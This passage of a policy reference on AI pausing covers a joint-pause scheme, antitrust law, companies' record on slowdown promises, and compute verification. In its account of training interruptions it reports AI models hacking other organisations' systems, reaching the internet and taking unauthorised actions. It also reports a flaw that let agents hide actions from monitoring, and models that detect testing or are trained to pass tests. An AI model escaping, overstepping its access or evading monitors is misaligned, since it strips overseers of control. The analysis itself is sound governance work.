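A conditional promise requires almost nothing of a company until the condition is met. Every company can make one and then wait for the others, and a single holdout near the frontier releases the others from their promises. Somebody also has to decide which companies count as near the frontier, what would prove that they had stopped, and when they may resume. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause has to specify who adjudicates. It also says that no institution yet has the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous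 to build.

If each company judges the evidence for itself, one that wants to resume can call it inadequate. Honest mistakes also do damage. If each round of the simple game carries a 20% chance that a false alarm sets off a permanent race, slowing down is worth less, and the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If spare compute has also raised the lone racer's payoff to 6, the required weight is 0.94. An independent judge who investigated an alarm before anyone retaliated would make the promise easier to keep.

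### A scheme for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how dangerous test results could trigger a joint pause. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
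3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards, which may be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this pause starts when somebody finds a specific danger in a particular model, and it has no fixed length. Companies that doubt the general case for slowing down might still accept it, since they would have to stop only if such a danger were found.

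Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead assesses how likely each is to break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | High |
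| Mutual auditor | One auditor that has a contract with each developer | The auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement |
| Legal requirement | A regulator with the power to fine | The regulator | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising in the near term and think the law should eventually require pausing. An auditor who tests everyone's models can also judge whether the condition for a pause has been met. But the scheme needs definitions of failure and of a "similar" model, which the paper leaves open. A narrow definition would let competitors carry on, while a broad one would stop work unrelated to the danger.

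Companies could also misuse the scheme. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, or a company that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Developers could train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Under a private contract, a company could pay the penalty and carry on, so Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue. They add that cloud providers could cut off computing power to a company that broke the pause. That would work against a developer that rents its chips, but not one that owns its data centres.

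In a survey cited in the paper, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their agreement with this principle is weak evidence of what a laboratory would do if it had a profitable model and its competitors' models had passed testing.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning the companies get no chance to justify them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because competitors who all produce less can usually charge more. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause as illegal per se, since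 the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company that relied on such leniency would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

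The features that make a joint pause credible also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. A written commitment, mutual inspections and penalties for cheating would all help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an agreement. A company can slow down on its own without that legal risk, but its competitors could then overtake it, so it has more reason to keep to a joint pause.

A joint cap on data-centre spending would probably carry more antitrust risk than a shared safety standard. Under a safety standard, each company could still build as much as it liked and sell as much computing as customers wanted. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on standards. A spending cap would directly limit how much computing the companies could sell, which could raise prices for every business that uses AI. It would also save the companies money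 and reduce their orders from chipmakers and builders, so a court might suspect a financial motive. A limit on research would be easier to defend if it shifted chips to serving customers, since it would increase the supply of existing services while delaying better models.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the subscribers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement. Even if they fail, the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the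 detailed talks that a verifiable pause would need.

### Proposed exemptions

Amodei asked the government in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman and Miller may well be right about sharing test results, but an agreement to hold back better models is much closer to a limit on output.

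In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a broader proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI to reduce serious security risks, including loss of human control. They would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction, but would not need its approval. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and with no substantial purpose other than reducing those risks. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

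The bill does not mention data-centre construction or investment, so it probably would not protect a spending cap. The rule about purpose could also cause trouble for companies that stood to save a lot of money by slowing down. The government would have to keep the notices secret, so the public could not compare companies' agreements with their actions.

Officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the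 administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable even if the companies sincerely fear AI, because the leading companies might profit from a truce, as tobacco companies did from the ban on broadcast advertising.

Official guidance has wider support. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to define kinds of AI safety work that they would not prosecute. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects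 to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would not stop consumers or state governments from suing.

As of mid-November, the companies still had no antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown. An exemption would make it legal for them to agree to one, but each company would still have to decide whether to keep its word. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring them to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. However, he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

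## Have AI companies kept their own promises to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their frontier training twice in the second half of 2026. They announced each interruption publicly only after it had begun, so the announcements were more reports than promises. Their record on promises made in advance is weaker. Anthropic withdrew its standing commitment to pause without ever announcing a pause under it, and OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it had pledged to safety research.

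### Policies that promised a pause

In September 2023, days before the six months proposed in the pause letter ran out, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it had the safeguards for it. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

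This promise hardly depended on what competitors did. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments first.

The policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In 2024 it admitted finishing one set of tests three days late, though it also extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

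Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on.

| | Policy of September 2023 | Revision of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | Whenever its safeguards fell behind the level its models required | When it believes that it has a significant lead and that the danger of catastrophe is significant |
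| If competitors carry on | Anthropic still stops, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may carry on too |
| Future safety measures | Requirements to meet before training more dangerous models | Public goals, which Anthropic may miss or change |
| Who judges | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports |

The newer promise is easier to believe because it requires less of Anthropic. A company that holds back only while it is well ahead gives up some of its lead but doesn't fall behind. The revised policy lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

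The revision also shows how little a company risks by changing a voluntary policy. In the compliance condition (G ≤ p × L), the chance of detection (p) was 100% because Anthropic published the new text, but the loss (L) was small. No regulator could fine the company, and customers evidently did not punish it, since its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Outsiders should give little weight to a promise that its maker can amend, because amending it risks little more than embarrassment.

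OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the "critical" risk tier until it could build better controls. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached that tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt in which many Astra workloads stopped until they could meet stricter security standards, while those that already met them continued. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

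In August OpenAI said only that Astra "may" have crossed the threshold, which left it unclear whether the pledge applied. The company itself judged both the danger and whether its controls were adequate, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the pledge or found a way around it. It did slow down to some extent, and Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

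### Earlier voluntary commitments

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a broader set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments, including security testing and research into AI's risks. The researchers scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

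A company that secured its weights without describing how would score zero, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on promises that nobody can check. None of the eight commitments required a company to slow down, so they were easier to keep than a pause would be.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, came closer to promising a pause. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds by a summit in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, and later missed its own May deadline for the final version.

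The closest precedent for a compute floor is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give a new safety team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it.

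Even if OpenAI had honoured the pledge, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only 20% of what the company had in 2023. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing power roughly tripled in each of the next two years, so that amount was only about 2% of what it had in 2025. OpenAI had also not named an auditor or published how much computing power the team used, so the public learned about the shortfall from former and current staff.

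### What company leaders endorsed in September 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, described at the start of this reference, came from employees and did not commit any company to slow down. But it may have made later promises a little more credible. Frontier companies depend on these employees, who may be more willing to object or resign if their employer breaks a promise now that they have publicly asked for a slowdown.

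By 9 September, OpenAI was already urging others to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cited a report that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary joint pause at a staff meeting.

Dario Amodei published his essay on the morning of 12 September. Endorsements followed over the next nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

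The only firm unilateral commitment in these statements was Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic much like an employee's. He left limits on the speed of progress to coordination between companies and governments, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman likewise said it did not mean stopping innovation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that a shift toward safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. The endorsements specified no rate of progress, start date or share of compute, so Musk, Altman and Hassabis could continue at almost any speed without clearly breaking their word.

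### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is more specific about safety procedures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should establish:

- monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
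- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Outsiders can check whether a company has appointed an auditor and set up a committee, but they would find it much harder to tell whether either has changed how the company trains its models. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could lead to something stricter.

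President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and Trump backed building more data centres at the same time, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports.

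### Four interruptions to training

The companies' actions are better evidence than the endorsements. The table covers pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it learns by trial and error from scores on its work.

| Company and period | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | Smaller runs, other research and work on products | Its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be critical |
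| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks; some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Claude models had taken unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, for up to 11 days | Product launches | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Work outside that pretraining run | To improve security and alignment before training |

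OpenAI kept working on products for customers throughout the restrictions in August, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 1 September, when it disclosed its own summer pause. Both companies had slowed some work before Amodei published his essay, so his call for pacing cannot explain those pauses.

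The 11 days in September run from the incident on the 20th to 1 October, when OpenAI says training resumed. The broad pause began later. OpenAI says it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, according to the incident report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had done so by 26 September, when Kahn (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The broad pause therefore lasted at least five days and at most eleven.

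OpenAI set conditions for ending this pause. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap in its network filters, then have testers attack the system again. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how it used its strongest models to look for ways out. Part of that work left evidence that others could check. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and that Brotli released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

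The evidence on OpenAI's own systems is less reassuring. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The Brotli flaw suggests that OpenAI used the pause for security work, but it doesn't show that training was safe to resume or that every frontier run had stopped.

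### What the interruptions cost

OpenAI says its summer security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, but estimates that the new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The monitoring keeps using that compute after a pause ends, so it may be stronger evidence of commitment than the pause itself.

The September pause left at most about $750 million of OpenAI's computing time unused, by a rough estimate that assumes the stopped work normally took half of the company's compute. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or about $1.5 billion for every 11 days. The real loss was probably smaller, because the full pause lasted less than 11 days and OpenAI used some of the time to test its defences.

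Anthropic's delay was longer, but it covered less of the company's research. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay might also seem substantial to a customer choosing between models. If Anthropic's revenue growth of 47% a quarter ran six weeks late, the company would take in about 16% less in each later quarter than it otherwise would, while that growth lasted.

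The delay may set back research by much less than its full length. The available estimates for other companies put the final training run of a released model at about 10% to 23% of research compute spending, so Anthropic could continue most of its experiments while pretraining waited. Even a complete halt would have a limited effect if the company's compute kept growing. In Gan's model of a single laboratory, described earlier, stopping all capability research for six weeks would delay the end of an 18-month programme by about three weeks if compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

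Anthropic also introduced a rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei described the rule as experimental and as a small first step toward a speed limit. If such models appeared every six months, the wait would take up about 8% of the time between them. If research sped up until they appeared every month, it would take up nearly half. The rule therefore delays research little now and would matter more if recursive self-improvement took hold, which is also when Anthropic would be most tempted to drop it.

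The transfer of staff could turn out to be the biggest sacrifice of these measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company can't replace them as quickly as it can reassign chips. Without a number or a duration, however, outsiders can't compare the transfer with the company's normal hiring and reorganisation. Some safety research may also improve capabilities.

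*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, presents these steps as part of a longer pattern of giving up revenue and commercial lead for the company's mission. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Competitors should therefore expect Anthropic to resume unless its view of the danger changes greatly.

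### Spending and share prices after 12 September

The calls for pacing did not lead to a visible cut in infrastructure spending. Basu writes that on 29 September, during its second pause, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion of new private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company preparing for a long halt might also want cash, but investors at that valuation would be paying for growth.

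Anthropic's compute commitments rose between its October and November filings, but the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the September statements. Companies negotiate large contracts for months, so talks on some of the deals they reported in the autumn probably began before Amodei's essay. Strong customer demand could also have raised the commitments enough to hide any reduction in planned research.

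Semiconductor shares dipped after the essay, but Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of public trading in November. This suggests investors did not expect the company's support for pacing to seriously damage its business. They may have thought that the slowdown would be short, or that safety would help the company attract customers.

None of the September promises covered construction, so companies can keep building without breaking them. Spending would be stronger evidence of bad faith if a company had promised to stop expanding or had no customers for the new capacity. But the extra chips increase what a company could gain from a later breakout, as the earlier worked examples showed.

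### Do the slowdowns show that the companies mean it?

Economists would ask whether an insincere company would have done the same things. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality. His example was education, which may help able workers stand out because they find it easier to complete.

The same idea applies to a company that delays a model. Let c be the cost of the delay, b the benefit it brings from goodwill or lighter regulation, and s the value that a sincere company places on the added safety. A company that cares nothing about safety will delay only if b is at least c. A sincere one will delay if b + s is at least c. The delay therefore separates the two only when

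b < c ≤ b + s

Suppose a delay costs $3 billion. If the delay brings $4 billion of goodwill, both kinds of company will delay, so outsiders can't tell from the delay which kind a company is. If it brings $1 billion, a company will delay only if it values the added safety at $2 billion or more.

OpenAI's two pauses are fairly weak signals by this test. Its models had attacked other companies' systems in July, and one had reached the internet in September after the first round of repairs. Another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention, so a company that cared only about profit might have stopped too. The pauses do show that OpenAI can halt its most advanced work at short notice. Some critics of a pause had doubted that this was practical.

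Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence because the company says no incident prompted it. But better security for its model weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so part of the benefit is commercial. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that such a false public statement would probably provoke a whistleblower. The first commenter's explanation is hard to rule out without the company's original schedule.

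The charge of convenient timing has more support in OpenAI's case. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September, GPT-6 Astra had already launched and was straining the company's computing power. Siddiqui notes that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to serve existing ones. A pause then would have freed research chips for paying customers and kept competitors from overtaking the new model. That lowers c, so the proposal is weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than it would have been a month before the launch. The lower c also makes the promise easier to keep while demand lasts.

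OpenAI and Anthropic also had investors to consider when they disclosed their summer pauses, because both were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share sales. Fortune (2026) observed that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Altman then postponed OpenAI's sale, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. By postponing, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money from the public, but it could still raise private capital. Anthropic announced its November delay after its sale, so it did not need the announcement to attract buyers for those shares.

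David Sacks made the accusation of regulatory capture most directly. Regulatory capture means rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large AI companies might, for example, welcome expensive audits that smaller competitors can't afford. On the night of 12 September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt. The midterm elections were 51 days away, as Berkowitz points out, and members of Congress were already calling for action.

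Anthropic partly met that challenge in November, when it delayed a model before Congress had passed any such rule and while competitors remained free to continue. A six-week delay helps smaller companies catch up, whereas regulatory capture is supposed to hold them back. But the delay would still be a small sacrifice for a law that protected Anthropic's position for years, and Amodei proposed legislation in the same essay. A company may also sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit it. The details of the law Anthropic supports will be better evidence than its stated motives, especially how much the rules would cost a new competitor compared with an established one.

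OpenAI's conduct during its September pause lends some support to the charge of continued racing. Basu reports that the company announced a new personal assistant and other products for autonomous AI on 29 September. The same day, the New York Times reported that senior managers had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models first broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had not promised to stop launching products, and it could pause research while still selling existing models. The report of dismissed warnings is more damaging, because OpenAI relies on the same leaders to judge when a pause should begin and end.

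On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such limits could still constrain a company if somebody else measured those improvements, but if OpenAI alone did so, it could raise the limits whenever its next model was ready.

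## How could outsiders check that a pause is being kept?

Outsiders know about the 2026 training interruptions mostly from the companies that carried them out. A competitor deciding whether to stay paused would want better evidence. The chance of catching a company that cheats (p in the compliance condition, G ≤ p × L) depends heavily on what inspectors have to look for.

### Building leaves more traces than research

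A frontier data centre usually takes a year or more to build, needs large cooling equipment and draws as much electricity as a town. Its owner must also buy chips that only a few suppliers can make. Inspectors therefore have several chances to notice the site before anyone can use it for research. But a company can switch an existing site from serving customers to capability research without changing the building, chips or power supply that inspectors would notice.

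A limit on building computing capacity is easier to verify than a limit on research, but verifying it tells outsiders little about research. Suppose a company owns a million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power. It stops building and says it has switched all its research chips to serving customers, but secretly keeps some on research. Satellite images show no construction, suppliers report no new orders and the electricity bill hardly changes. If the pause limited only building, the secret research would not violate it.

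To catch a company moving chips from customers' work to its own research, inspectors could compare the computing time the company has with the time its customers bought. A million chips supply 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records leave 5% of those hours unexplained, 50,000 chips could be doing research. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 12 days. A run the size of Grok-3's, which was 22 times larger, would take them almost nine months. The company could therefore hide a lot of experiments in a 5% gap, but it would struggle to hide a full frontier training run.

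Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight chips are less than 0.001% of the company's million chips. But the company would eventually have to test its ideas at scale, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

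A limit on building also helps inspectors enforce a limit on use, because it fixes the number of chips they have to account for. As a company adds chips, it can hide its old research programme in a smaller and smaller share of them, as calculated earlier. If it couldn't add any, the programme would need the same share throughout the pause, unless the company's algorithms improved.

| Method | Can it reveal a new data centre? | Can it reveal a switch to research at an existing one? | Is it ready? |
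|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, if it covers every large buyer | No | Researchers can trace most chips to an owner, but a compulsory worldwide registry is a proposal |
| Satellite images | Usually, above about 10 megawatts | No | Yes |
| Power records | At large sites | Rarely | Yes, where electricity companies cooperate |
| Site inspections | Yes | Only with access to machines and records | Yes, where the owner or the law allows them |
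| Records of compute use | No | Yes, if they are complete and honest | Companies keep records, but outsiders can't yet verify them fully |
| Hardware features | Yes, if chips report their location | In principle | Mostly prototypes |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, with enough access | In use at Anthropic since August 2026, on a small scale |

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

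*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing an international agreement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. For each task, the paper looks for an enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute below which a method stops working. For example, a method that reliably finds a project using 100,000 chips may fail to find one that needs only 100.

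Tracking new chips should remain possible even for small projects, because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced chips. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A registry could record each chip's path from the factory to a monitored data centre.

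Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a closer search, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and the sites Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

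Satellites can help to find the rest, but only above a certain size.

| Compute at the site | Power | What an observer could see from outside | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the other two ranges |
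| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, an automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all four below that size. Small data centres are also harder to find in electricity records. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, though it could come from a factory or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified. A 0.1-megawatt data centre uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial building, and there are millions of those.

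Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that searches for hidden sites become unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Even so, 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two months. That would not produce a frontier model in 2026, but the same chips could support a great deal of research.

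The paper expresses more confidence about sites that inspectors already know about, partly because inspectors could switch off the chips there if all other checks failed. That would stop the cheating, but it would also stop the company from serving customers. A company with idle chips is much keener to restart them, so the shutdown works only while inspectors stay to keep them off.

### Checking what known chips are doing

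Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on frontier AI research. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five with the use of known chips, and three with stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense, such as having world leaders declare publicly that secret research is a serious offence.

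Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. He suggests copying a US programme that gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Staff have already revealed that OpenAI broke its pledge of compute for safety research. But whistleblowing may become less reliable as AI agents take over research, because a secret project will need fewer people who could report it.

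Scher prefers automated checks at companies that have agreed to inspection. An AI system would read the company's code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations to inspectors, which would protect most of the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system read all the code, and that neither the company nor the system was sabotaging the check.

Another of his proposals would make small secret experiments less valuable. Inspectors would examine the code for training runs on large monitored clusters and look for methods nobody knew before the pause. A company might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors could find the algorithm there. This wouldn't work against a company or country with a large hidden cluster.

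Records of compute use help only if the company can't falsify them. An inspector can choose part of a declared training run, repeat it on trusted machines and see whether the result matches. That would expose a false description of declared work, but not work the company left out of its records. Inspectors on site could look for unrecorded work by counting machines and measuring their power use and network traffic.

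Such measurements may distinguish training from inference, but the company in the example could still use inference to run AI agents that do research. To tell those agents from customers, inspectors would need to screen the models' prompts and answers. Many AI companies already do this to detect prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. He expects it to be much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything. The screening would also expose customers' conversations to more surveillance.

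Inspectors could test the company's models instead of monitoring its chips. If the models improved during a pause, the company would have to explain why. Testing costs little and reveals few secrets, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a company could hide its best model.

Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, and chips that can connect only to a fixed group of other chips. The paper, co-written by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, acknowledges that some of these features are not ready. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that chip monitoring needs to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

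A limit on building would delay these features, because they would come mainly with new chips. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips bought after a new rule takes effect will make up 60% of its compute within a year. If the company can't buy new chips, inspectors will have to rely on other methods for as long as it uses its old chips.

No single method has to catch every violation. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing secret research, whistleblowers a 20% chance of reporting it and compute records a 15% chance of revealing it. If these chances are independent, the combined chance of detection is

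p = 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85) = 52%

That would deter the example laboratory for about five months if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or indefinitely if G stayed at $13 billion. In practice the chances are probably not fully independent, because a company that denies inspectors access can also restrict its records and warn its staff not to talk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

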